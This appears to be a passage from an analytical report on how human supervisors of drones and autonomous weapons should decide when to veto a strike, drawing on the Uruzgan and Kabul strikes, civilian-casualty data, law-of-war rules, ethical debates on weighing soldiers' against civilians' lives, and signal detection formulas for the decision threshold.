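The death counts probably differ partly because the Americans handed over the bodies to local officials at the scene, so the two governments did not work from one agreed examination of the dead. Some of the counts are also upper or lower limits, so "up to 23" does not contradict "at least 15", a figure from a later newspaper article. ISAF Joint Command's *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (2010), the first official statement, described the target as "suspected insurgents" and gave no total. Headquarters also took about 12 hours to report the civilian casualties, although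 the Predator's video had shown women and children after the attack. The investigation nevertheless concluded that everyone in the vehicles was a civilian.

### Safe observers who disagreed

The Predator crew was safe and had hours to look, the benefits Strawser expects from distance, but they still mistook a group of civilians for an attacking force.

Some of the error came from poor evidence. The drone's video was grainy, and infrared for much of the time. The sensor operator had zoomed in on the pickup, whose visible passengers were all male, so the women and children in the other vehicles were mostly out of sight. Gregory notes that the crew spent much longer debating the make of the vehicles than discussing who was in them. They could see the vehicles more clearly than the people, and cars were more familiar to them than rural Afghans.

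But a poor view would have made the crew equally unsure about weapons and children. Instead, they were quick to see weapons in indistinct shapes and slow to accept that a small figure was a child, even when trained analysts said so. They needed far less evidence to judge the vehicles hostile than to judge them harmless, which is what we would expect from a low criterion.

The analysts in Florida were just as safe as the crew and watched the same video, so self-threat cannot explain why the crew discounted the children and the analysts reported them. Unlike the crew, the analysts were trained to interpret such images. Only the crew were in radio contact with the soldiers, through a controller who had already called the vehicles "bad" and said that he wanted to destroy them. The pilot told investigators, "I am in that situation along with them".

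Gregory thinks this involvement is the central problem. In Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), he argues that video immerses a drone crew in the soldiers' situation and makes the crew feel responsible for it, so that almost anything an Afghan does nearby looks hostile. Crews like to say they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. The pilot's remark fits this theory, but the crew's talk about the truck sounds more like eagerness to fire than worry about the soldiers. One strike also cannot show whether the analysts would have made the same mistake if they had been on the radio and the crew had been typing.

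The ground commander's conduct fits poorly with the argument from distance. He was in danger, yet at 05:22 he was holding out for better evidence while observers who were much safer offered him reasons to fire. He eventually approved the attack, but by then the crew had told him about men and weapons without mentioning children. The helicopter pilots, whom a gunman on the ground could have shot at, stopped the attack. Their decision is weaker evidence of restraint, because they had already fired their missiles and had a much closer view than anyone else.

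The strike is also hard to explain as a reasoned judgment about the harm a missed attacker would do. The vehicles were about 12 kilometres away on bad roads, and the investigators found "no urgent need to engage". Watching for another hour would have added little risk to the soldiers, and stopping the vehicles would have shown whether they were a threat. An observer calmly weighing the harms should have preferred either course to a strike, unless he was already convinced that an attack was under way.

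The observers probably saw a threat largely because they expected one. Radio intercepts had established that Taliban fighters near Khod wanted to attack, but nobody knew where the messages were coming from. When the passengers got back into their vehicles just as a Taliban commander told his men to move, the observers took the coincidence as confirmation. The ground commander later said that every radio transmission had been followed by an equal reaction on the ground. With enough messages and movement over several hours, some were bound to match by chance.

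### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation from Afghanistan, a bomber attacked the crowds at Kabul's airport and killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. On 29 August, the people tracking a car in the city believed it was carrying the next bomb, and a US drone fired on it. The strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians.

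The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes it. He found that the people involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat, based mainly on their interpretation of the intelligence and eight hours of watching the car and its occupants. The car posed no risk to US forces, and they were also wrong about who was in the target area.

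Said found no violation of the law. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. He recommended procedures to counter it, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how crews check for civilians before firing.

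Confirmation bias can make an observer falsely confident the longer he watches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially puts the chance that a car is carrying a bomb at 10 percent. Each hour, the driver does something that an innocent man and a bomber are equally likely to do, such as loading a container. The observer wrongly treats each act as 1.5 times as likely to come from a bomber as from an innocent man. After eight hours he will put the chance at 74 percent, although he has learned nothing. More time to look increases sensitivity only if the observer interprets what he sees fairly.

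A crew may also watch a target for hours and still have only moments to decide when it reaches a place where a strike seems possible. The fact sheet classes the strike with "time-constrained scenarios" and stresses that the people who carried it out had less time to assess the information than the investigators did.

The Kabul strike is weaker evidence than Uruzgan about the effect of personal safety, because the fact sheet does not say where each of the 22 people was, and some may have been near enough to the airport to fear for themselves. It is better evidence that people can lower their criterion by reasoning about the harm a missed attack would do. The earlier bomb had killed at least 183 people and a second might have killed as many, so even someone who felt no alarm could have decided to fire on fairly thin evidence. But the bombing also made people expect another bomber and presumably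 made them afraid for the troops. All three influences would have lowered the criterion, and the investigation could not measure them separately.

Both strikes are known in detail because civilians died and the military investigated. A crew that watches a car for eight hours and correctly leaves it alone does not prompt that kind of investigation, and there is little public record of the strikes that 22 crew members told Campo they had helped stop or change. The two cases cannot show how often remote crews make this mistake, or whether soldiers within range would have made it more often. They do show that a person who is safe and has plenty of time can still make it.

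### Strikes for troops in contact

Finding out whether danger to troops makes such mistakes more common requires a record of many strikes. The best-known public attempt to compile one is Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008). The organization built a database of every reported airstrike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008, using the Air Force's daily summaries, which cover only fixed-wing aircraft. It estimated civilian deaths from its own interviews and from hospitals, the press, the UN, the Afghan human rights commission and an office that advised aid groups on security.

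| Period | Airstrikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Planned strikes with civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 1 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 1 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | at least 119 | Not stated |

In 2006 and 2007, about 33 of the 35 strikes that killed civilians were unplanned. Many were responses to calls from ground troops under attack. Human Rights Watch concluded that planned strikes rarely harmed civilians and that nearly all the strikes with many civilian deaths were rapid responses.

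The number of strikes of each kind is missing. If 94 percent of all strikes had been unplanned, unplanned strikes would have been no more likely than planned ones to kill civilians. That assumption is extreme, but unplanned strikes may well have been much more common, because the US was using air power to support small ground forces. The pattern suggests that unplanned strikes were riskier but doesn't show by how much.

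"Unplanned" strikes also include more than "troops in contact". Some hit insurgents who had retreated into villages, and US forces justified others as self-defence against an attack that had not yet begun. In Kapisa province in March 2007, two men fired a rocket at a US outpost, missed, and were seen entering a compound. An aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing nine civilians. No US ground troops were fighting the men at the time, and a relative said that American soldiers had searched the house the day before and seen women and children there.

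Not all of the deaths came from mistaking a civilian for an attacker, the error that matters most for the argument about fear. A farmer in Arghandab district said that Taliban fighters had shot at US troops from his house and refused to let his family leave. American fire killed two of his sons and two of his brothers. The Americans were right that there were fighters in the house, so a stricter criterion for identifying fighters would not have prevented these deaths, though a better check for civilians might have.

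Planned strikes differ in other ways too. Planners can watch a building for days and estimate who else a bomb will hit, while a pilot answering an urgent call may be unable to do either. Special forces teams were small and lightly armed, so they needed aircraft quickly when they met a larger enemy force. Haste and poor information would cause more mistakes even if nobody in the aircraft feared for the troops.

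Events after July 2007 suggest that commanders can change the risk to civilians without changing how safe aircrews are. The US and NATO announced that they would use smaller bombs and delay attacks where civilians might be hurt, and US planners said they had orders not to turn to airstrikes immediately when troops came under fire. Only 49 of that year's 321 civilian deaths came in the five months after the changes, although aircraft were dropping more bombs. Human Rights Watch warns that the fighting had also moved to thinly populated mountains, which may explain much of the drop. Deaths rose again in 2008.

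### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

The Human Rights Watch figures do not separate drones from crewed aircraft. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, compared the two for the US military, using classified data on air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran an organization that campaigned for civilians in war, published the result in the journal *PRISM* in 2013. In a passage quoted by Geographical Imaginations, they wrote that drone operations were "statistically more likely to cause civilian casualties" than crewed aircraft operations, and they named limited training as one reason.

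According to the unclassified summary of Lewis's study, the difference was about tenfold per engagement, but drones and crewed aircraft caused similar numbers of civilian casualties "per incident". Lewis later explained to Geographical Imaginations that an engagement is any use of force against a target, while an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. A drone strike was therefore about ten times as likely as a crewed aircraft strike to harm civilians, but the strikes that did harm civilians harmed about the same number with either type of aircraft.

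Drones accounted for only 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan at the time. If their share of engagements was similar, then even with a tenfold risk they would have caused only 34 to 39 percent of the incidents.

A civilian casualty rate ten times higher for drones is still hard to reconcile with the idea that safer crews are more careful. If danger to the crew were the main cause of civilian casualties, drones should have had the lower rate. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of danger, because both kinds of crew may have faced almost none. Afghan insurgents posed far less of a threat to a fast jet than to a soldier on foot.

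Lewis and Vavrichek describe the causes that recurred when analysts reconstructed the drone incidents one by one. Operators and image analysts had too little training in telling civilians from combatants, recognizing normal behaviour and waiting before a strike. Drone operations also spread the work over many places, so someone often knew a fact that would have stopped the strike but did not get it to the person deciding, as at Uruzgan. Crews often knew little about the area around the target. They tended to use small weapons to limit the damage, but sometimes had to fire again and then hit people who had come to help.

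Poor coordination can also kill the troops a crew is trying to protect. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a strike in Helmand province, made while a platoon was under fire, that killed some of the American troops the crew wanted to protect. The drone crew was in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and a mission coordinator in California.

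None of these causes is fear, and better training could reduce several of them without moving anyone closer to the enemy. Because the data are classified, the public cannot check whether drones and jets had similar missions. If commanders gave drones more of the targets that were hard to identify or hidden among civilians, drones would have had a worse record even with equally good crews. Lewis says the tenfold figure covers only one country and one period.

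A later comparison shows that mission type can badly distort such figures. Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise than Manned Aircraft*, estimated that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft. But as the South China Morning Post's *No, President Obama, drones kill more civilians than pilots do* points out, the drone strikes were in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, while the crewed aircraft were bombing conventional battlefields such as Iraq and Syria. The two groups had different targets, intelligence and rules. Their death counts also came from different sources, and Zenko and Wolf admit that no wholly reliable data exist.

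Looking at changes within a single drone campaign avoids some of these problems. For the US campaign in Pakistan, Lewis and Vavrichek use counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. Before 2008, 64 percent of the strikes killed civilians. The share fell to 34 percent in 2008 and 2009, and to about 13 percent from 2010 onwards. The drone crews were out of their targets' reach throughout, and few of the strikes can have been responses to urgent calls from American troops under fire, since the US had hardly any forces there. Some of the dead were bystanders near a real target, and press reports from remote areas are unreliable. Even so, the crews' safety cannot explain a fivefold fall, because it did not change.

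## How much a missed attacker and a dead civilian should count

The strike records show how often crews killed civilians, but not whether a crew demanded too little evidence before firing. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrongful engagement nearly always kills an innocent person, while a wrongful veto may do no harm or may lead to many deaths.

### What a wrongful veto costs

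A police officer who fails to shoot a man with a raised gun may be dead within a second. A remote supervisor who wrongly stops a weapon from firing at an attacker often gets another chance, because the man is still on her screen and she can let the weapon fire a minute or an hour later. The expected harm from her error is the chance that he does harm before anyone gets another chance to fire, multiplied by the harm he does.

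The table applies this to the officer and to three situations a remote supervisor may face. The numbers are invented and apply only if the target is an attacker, since otherwise the veto was correct.

| Situation | Assumption | Expected deaths from failing to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Officer facing a gun | Even chance that the gunman kills him | 0.5 |
| Only a drone is at risk | The attacker shoots down the drone | 0 |
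| Troops nearby but not engaged | 2 percent chance of an attack before the next opportunity to fire, killing two | 0.04 |
| Troops under fire | One death every ten minutes, with the next opportunity in three minutes | 0.3 |

If a wrongful engagement would kill one civilian and all lives count equally, the last column is also the cost ratio.

When only a drone is at risk, losing it may leave troops relying on it without cover for a while, but no one dies as a direct result.

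In the Uruzgan strike, for example, troops were nearby but not engaged. Suppose the people in the distant vehicles had been fighters, with a 2 percent chance of getting past the aircraft and killing five soldiers. Holding fire would then have led to 0.1 expected soldier deaths. The strike killed up to 23 people, so the ratio of expected soldier deaths to deaths from the strike is about 0.004.

Kabul shows that the ratio can be high before any shooting starts. If the car had been carrying a bomb, and had an even chance of reaching a crowd and killing 100 people before anyone could fire again, wrongly vetoing the strike would have meant 50 expected deaths, five times the ten the strike caused.

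The harm from a missed attacker also varies widely once troops are under fire. If the supervisor in the table could fire again after 30 seconds instead of three minutes, her error would cause 0.05 expected deaths. If a machine gun had caught a platoon in the open and was killing a soldier every minute, three soldiers would die during a three-minute delay.

Designers have some control over how much harm a mistaken veto does. It does less harm if it postpones the attack than if it cancels it for good. If the weapon keeps tracking the man after a veto, so that the supervisor can still release it half a minute later, she can reasonably veto more attacks, because she can reverse a veto but not a wrongful engagement.

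An attacker who escapes might also kill someone next month, but counting every such possibility would make almost any wrongful veto look disastrous. The law limits what an army may count when it weighs the value of an attack against harm to bystanders. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, quotes an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary under which armies should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or appear only in the long term.

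### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which amounts to a duty to veto.

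A supervisor who knows that the man on her screen is a civilian has a duty not to let the weapon target him, however much danger the troops are in. The relative weight of a missed attacker and a dead civilian matters only when she is unsure whether the man is a civilian.

Article 50 does not specify how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt were enough, an army could hardly ever fire at a fighter out of uniform. In its guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the ICRC asks for the certainty that is reasonably achievable given circumstances such as the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake could do to the army's own forces or to civilians. The guidance therefore covers both the danger of missing an attacker and the danger of killing a civilian, but it gives no figures for weighing them and is not binding.

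"Feasible" is just as vague. Luban argues that it can't mean everything technically possible regardless of the danger, and that armies can't use it to excuse skipping every precaution that adds the slightest risk. Many precautions, such as looking again or asking an image analyst, require only time from a remote supervisor, so more of them are usually feasible for her than for a soldier in danger.

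The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is a better guide to what American crews must do. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the original 2015 edition denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department reversed that position on 31 July 2023. Under the new text, quoted in another Lieber Institute commentary, commanders are to presume that a person is protected from attack unless the available information "indicates" that he is a military objective. The presumption is described as a "starting point" for good-faith judgment. The revision also added a section on verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

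*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters. The department had raised a similar objection itself before 2023, partly because a presumption might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, expects the change to have little practical effect and to cause some confusion about how to apply it.

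For drone crews, Voss is probably right. The presumption is enough to decide how to treat a person when nothing suggests he is a fighter, but crews considering a strike usually have some information. The crew at Uruzgan would have said their information indicated an attacking force. The manual does not specify how strong the indication must be.

### Self-defence on someone else's behalf

A crew that is in no danger can still fire in self-defence. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's Standing Rules of Engagement, commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". Unit self-defence extends to other US forces in the vicinity, so a crew in Nevada flying a drone over Afghanistan can fire to protect a US patrol below it.

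The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) gives the definition of hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force". The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army guide for military lawyers, says that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A crew may therefore fire at someone who has not attacked anyone, because it predicts that he will.

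Such predictions often go wrong. The Harvard clinic describes the difficulty of judging hostile intent as a major reason US forces killed or injured civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gaston (2017) reports that troops in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to a convoy, ran away when soldiers approached, or were tending irrigation ditches.

At Uruzgan, the rules may even have shaped what the crew looked for. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) identifies three things the people involved had to establish for the strike to comply: weapons in the vehicles, "military aged males", and movement they could call tactical manoeuvring. They also had to dismiss the possibility that women and children were present. People who work through such a list are likely to search harder for evidence that permits an attack than for evidence against it.

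A strict reading of "imminent" would cover only attacks that might come before the next opportunity to stop them, so the right to fire would depend closely on how much harm a wrongful veto could do. The broader reading can allow a crew to fire even when waiting would do almost no harm, as was true at Uruzgan.

The broader reading has also spread beyond conventional battlefields. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston, 2019) describes how the United States came to justify drone strikes and special forces operations there as individual and unit self-defence, although the legal basis there is more controversial.

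### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have replaced the 2023 presumption, but it has loosened other limits. The Week's *Trump's military makeover* cites a CBS News report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broadened the range of people US forces could target in airstrikes and special operations raids. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), he also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm to civilians. In March 2026 he complained publicly about "stupid rules of engagement".

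The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has also let much of its civilian protection programme lapse. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that the department had stopped funding the programme's data platform and lost or reassigned many of the staff, although Hegseth had not announced a decision on proposals to change the programme. The department may therefore not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

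That policy still seems formally in force, because the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum of 9 June, lists it among its references. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported in August that the department might partly restore the programme after a backlash.

The presumption may be unchanged, but a supervisor with fewer specialists to ask may know less about who is in a building, which would lower her sensitivity. She may also conclude from Hegseth's remarks that her superiors will forgive a wrongful engagement more readily than a wrongful veto. No published study has measured either effect.

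### The dispute over soldiers' and civilians' lives

The law does not specify how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a ranking. As Luban summarizes it, a state must protect its own civilians, and others under its "effective control", ahead of its soldiers, but its soldiers come ahead of enemy civilians outside its control. They argue that a soldier is a "citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state owes him a justification for risking his life.

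The political philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that the nationality of civilians is irrelevant. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had captured a kibbutz and Israeli soldiers had to retake it. The civilians inside are Israelis in the first version, American supporters of Israel in the second, American protesters against Israeli policy in the third, and Lebanese villagers brought in as human shields in the last. Soldiers would accept some risk to spare the Israelis. Margalit and Walzer argue that no difference in nationality or opinion could justify accepting less risk for the other groups.

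In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin objected that a kibbutz inside Israel is under Israel's effective control, so their rule already protects everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not need to fight its way into a place it controls. Their answer seems stronger than the objection, but it does not show that a state owes foreign civilians as much protection as its own soldiers.

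The same exchange contains a disagreement over whether soldiers must accept danger to spare civilians, which matters more for remote supervision. Kasher and Yadlin accept that an army must bear some cost to spare civilians, but say that "cost" need not mean danger to soldiers. They point to Israel's leaflets, nonlethal warning fire and more than 150,000 telephone calls during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. They argue that once an army has made such efforts, the state cannot justify endangering its troops to protect the civilians who remain.

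Margalit and Walzer reply that some people stay because they are ill, are caring for a relative, fear looters or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out whether civilians have left, and doing so will probably put soldiers at risk. A drone crew can sometimes avoid that risk by checking a street without sending anyone into it.

Margalit and Walzer's claim concerns people whom an army's own attack puts in danger. They do not claim that a state owes foreigners everything it owes its citizens. In a later exchange of letters (Sternhell, Margalit and Walzer), they give health care as an example of something the United States owes Americans but not Afghans.

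David Luban, a legal philosopher at Georgetown University, agrees with them about nationality and adds a different argument. A soldier has a special duty to protect his own people from the enemy's violence, but here the soldier's own violence endangers civilians. Everyone has a duty not to harm innocent people, whatever their nationality, just as a driver must be as careful around foreign pedestrians as around those at home.

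Luban also tries to say how much risk soldiers should accept. He compares two tactics, one safer for soldiers and the other safer for civilians. His "risk transfer ratio" is the extra risk that the first tactic imposes on civilians divided by the risk that it spares the soldiers. He argues that soldiers may not choose the first tactic if the ratio is above one, because all lives have equal worth. Professional honour may require them to keep the ratio lower, perhaps much lower.

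Luban's main example comes from the First World War. Frank Richards, a British soldier clearing cellars in France, shouted a warning before he threw in each grenade, in case civilians were below. Luban supposes that one occupied cellar in ten contains German soldiers, and that after a warning they would have an even chance of killing or injuring Richards. The warning then exposes Richards to a 5 percent risk per occupied cellar, while a grenade thrown without a warning is certain to kill or injure any civilians inside.

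Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1. For cellars with one person in each, it is 18 to 1, because a tenth of the cellars contain no civilian. Either figure is far above his limit, so Richards should shout. But Luban also thinks a risk as high as 50 percent would be too much to ask of a soldier, so the size of the risk matters as well as the ratio.

Richards's situation at the cellar resembles a supervisor's because he does not know who is inside. Most of the wider dispute is about bystanders whom an army expects to harm while attacking a real target. A supervisor may instead mistake a civilian for the target. The arguments in that dispute apply to her error only if she is weighing a real possibility that the person is an attacker.

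Luban accepts that anyone may have personal reasons to prefer his own life to a stranger's. He suggests leaving the decision to the officers who write the rules, partly because they are not choosing between themselves and someone else. A remote supervisor, unlike Richards, isn't making that choice either, so she cannot appeal to a soldier's natural preference for his own survival.

A remote supervisor may still prefer her comrades. Luban cites the ethicist Michael Gross, who asked US military medical officers whether they would use their only treatment kit on a wounded comrade or on a wounded enemy or ally. They overwhelmingly chose the comrade, "because he's our brother". Luban replies that loyalty cannot settle the matter, because if it did, an army could reduce its duties to civilians by training its soldiers to care more about one another.

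### The cost ratios each position allows

To compare the positions, let *w* be the number of civilian deaths an army may risk to prevent one death among its own troops. Then

cost ratio = *w* × (expected troop deaths from a wrongful veto) ÷ (civilian deaths from a wrongful engagement)

Luban's limit makes *w* at most 1, and his appeal to honour would make it smaller. Margalit and Walzer say only that soldiers must accept some risk, but not risks that are suicidal or make the mission impossibly difficult. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, classify Margalit and Walzer as giving civilian lives priority, which implies a *w* below 1.

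Kasher and Yadlin's ranking implies a *w* above 1 for civilians outside a state's control but gives no figure. The philosopher Jeff McMahan notes that some versions of the view permit soldiers to impose a risk on civilians even to avoid a smaller risk to themselves.

The table uses 0.5, 1 and 3 as examples and assumes that a mistake kills one civilian.

| Situation | Soldier counts half (*w* = 0.5) | Equal worth (*w* = 1) | Soldier counts triple (*w* = 3) |
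|---|---|---|---|
| Only a drone is at risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Troops nearby but not engaged | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Troops under fire | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Platoon caught in the open by a machine gun | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |

All three positions should agree when only a drone is at risk, because even Kasher and Yadlin accept losses that don't endanger soldiers.

In the other cases, the situation can affect the ratio more than the relative weight given to soldiers' and civilians' lives. Moving across a row changes the ratio sixfold, while moving from troops nearby to the platoon in the open changes it 75-fold. When troops are nearby but not engaged, a wrongful veto would be the worse error only if a soldier's life counted for more than 25 civilian lives. So a supervisor often has more to gain from learning how soon an attack could come than from deciding whose life counts for more.

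This comparison fails if Kasher and Yadlin's ranking is absolute, because the slightest danger to a soldier would then outweigh any number of foreign civilians. Their doctrine also requires proportionality, so they can't mean that the ranking is always absolute. But under the doctrine, when nobody can estimate the probability of a threat, an army should compare the worst possible outcomes and rank them by the state's duties. A supervisor who followed that rule would let the weapon fire to protect a soldier even if the target was probably a farmer. The doctrine limits this by requiring reliable and convincing evidence before an army treats someone as a terrorist, though evidence that is only probable can be enough.

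Margalit and Walzer would probably object to putting a number on *w*. Walzer asks soldiers to intend not to harm civilians and to show it by taking precautions, and a favourable ratio would not excuse a soldier who skipped one. Luban uses numbers mainly to explain his reasoning, and he excludes some considerations entirely. In his view, an army may not count a soldier once as a human being and again as a military asset. It also may not give his life extra weight to reflect voters' dislike of casualties, because the most faint-hearted public would then have the greatest licence to kill foreign civilians.

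Luban holds that soldiers normally owe civilians more care than an attack from a distance allows, but he accepts that a surrounded unit fighting for its life may owe them less. A crew is most likely to learn of such an emergency by radio from the unit itself, and the crew will have little time to check the report.

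## Which criterion the costs set for a veto

A crew that hears over the radio that a platoon is in mortal danger learns about the costs of a wrong decision, but gets no evidence about whether the man on its screen is hostile. To use a cost ratio, a supervisor has to work out from it how sure she must be that he is hostile before she allows the shot.

### How sure a supervisor has to be

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, given everything the supervisor knows. Let C_FA be the cost of a wrongful engagement and C_M the cost of a wrongful veto (the letters stand for false alarm and miss). If she lets the engagement proceed, she is wrong only if the target is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If she vetoes it, she is wrong only if he is hostile, and the expected cost is p × C_M. She should let the machine fire when a veto has the higher expected cost:

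p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, she should let the machine fire whenever the target is more likely than not to be hostile. A probability of 17 percent is enough if a wrongful veto is five times as bad as a wrongful engagement, but she needs 83 percent if the reverse is true. The threshold is 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so the ratio of 0.04 for troops who are nearby but not engaged requires 96 percent.

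Doctors face the same choice when they read mammograms. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, suggest that a 5 percent chance of cancer may justify further imaging or a biopsy. By the formula, that threshold makes sense if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold this low is easier to accept in a clinic, where a false alarm leads to another test, than in a war, where it kills someone.

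Each cost in the formula is the difference in payoff between the right decision and the error. The general version therefore adds the benefit of being right to the cost of being wrong. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it in 1954, and Swets and colleagues present it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example in which a person using an alert system earns 10 points for any correct decision, loses 10 for a false alarm and loses 20 for a miss. C_FA is therefore 20 and C_M is 30, which puts the threshold at 40 percent.

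In one example, the system reports a signal, but the person's own evidence points strongly the other way. The combined evidence leaves an 8 percent chance that the signal is real. The person rejects it and loses 20 points because it was real, but rejecting it was still the right decision. A supervisor who vetoes a strike on a real attacker may likewise have used the right criterion.

### From a probability to a criterion

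A supervisor seldom knows p directly. She sees a figure that looks more or less hostile and has to judge the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that appearance is among attackers as among civilians. If a long object on the shoulder is three times as common among attackers, its likelihood ratio is 3. In the picture of two bell curves, the ratio is the height of the attackers' curve at that level of apparent hostility divided by the height of the civilians' curve there.

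Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds that the man is hostile by the likelihood ratio. If P is the probability of hostility before she looks, she should let the machine fire when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − P) / P] × [C_FA / C_M]

The usual name for the right-hand side is β (beta). *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the last step, which turns β into a position on the line:

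c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and c, as before, is the distance from the midpoint between the two peaks. Expectations and costs enter this formula in the same way. Doubling the odds that the man is hostile moves the best criterion exactly as far as doubling the cost of missing him.

### What the machine's choice adds

A supervisor with a veto sees people whom the machine has already selected for attack, rather than a random sample of passers-by. She should take that into account before looking at the video.

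*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) presents the closest published model of the supervisor's situation. In it, an autonomous weapon detects everything in an area, classifies each object as a target or as "noise", and starts to engage the targets. The operator either has to approve each engagement or has a veto. In both arrangements, she has her own evidence and chooses the action with the better expected payoff. The model leaves out time, so the two arrangements have the same best criterion and differ only in which choice requires her to act.

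The operator in the model uses a low criterion for objects the machine has classified as targets and a high one for the rest. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this idea, known as the contingent-criterion model, in 1985, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the usual account of how people work with a machine that answers yes or no. A supervisor who has only a veto needs just the low criterion, because she reviews only the people the machine has classified as targets.

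How low it should be depends on how reliable the machine is. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the adjustment, which in terms of odds is

odds of hostility after the machine's choice = odds before × (machine's hit rate / machine's false-alarm rate)

A machine that chose attackers and civilians equally often would leave the odds unchanged.

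### A worked example

Suppose that 10 percent of the people a weapon tracks are hostile, and without a veto it would fire on 95 percent of the hostile people and 5 percent of the others. The supervisor has a d′ of 1.5, and her evidence is independent of the weapon's. These numbers are illustrative.

Of 1,000 people the machine tracks, 100 are hostile. It selects 95 of them, along with 45 of the 900 who are not hostile. Selection raises the odds that a person is hostile from 1:9 to 19:9, or a probability of 68 percent. Nearly a third of the machine's engagements would therefore be wrongful, even though it classifies 95 percent of the people it tracks correctly.

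With equal costs, β is 9/19, or 0.47, and the best criterion is ln(0.47)/1.5, or about −0.5. The supervisor should veto only if what she sees is at least 2.1 times as common among civilians as among attackers. She then stops 60 percent of wrongful engagements and 11 percent of rightful ones. The table gives results for other cost ratios, including three from the earlier comparison of situations, with soldiers' and civilians' lives counting equally.

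| Cost ratio | Situation | Probability of hostility needed | Best criterion (c) | Wrongful engagements vetoed | Rightful engagements vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Troops nearby but not engaged | 96% | 1.65 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.2 | Wrongful engagement five times as bad | 83% | 0.57 | 91% | 43% |
| 0.3 | Troops under fire | 77% | 0.30 | 85% | 33% |
| 1 | Equal costs | 50% | −0.50 | 60% | 11% |
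| 3 | Platoon caught in the open | 25% | −1.23 | 32% | 2% |
| 5 | Wrongful veto five times as bad | 17% | −1.57 | 21% | 1% |

When troops are nearby but not engaged, a supervisor who weighs the costs correctly will veto four out of five attacks on real enemies, even though this looks far too timid.

At the other end of the table, the criterion may be too low to be lawful. With a cost ratio of 5, the rule lets the machine fire on a man who is nearly five times as likely to be a civilian as an attacker. A supervisor with that evidence could hardly claim her information "indicates" a military objective, as the Pentagon's manual requires. The law may therefore require a minimum probability that the target is an attacker, whatever the costs, though neither the manual nor the Geneva protocol gives a figure. If the minimum were 50 percent, she would have to use the criterion for equal costs even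 when a wrongful veto was the worse error.

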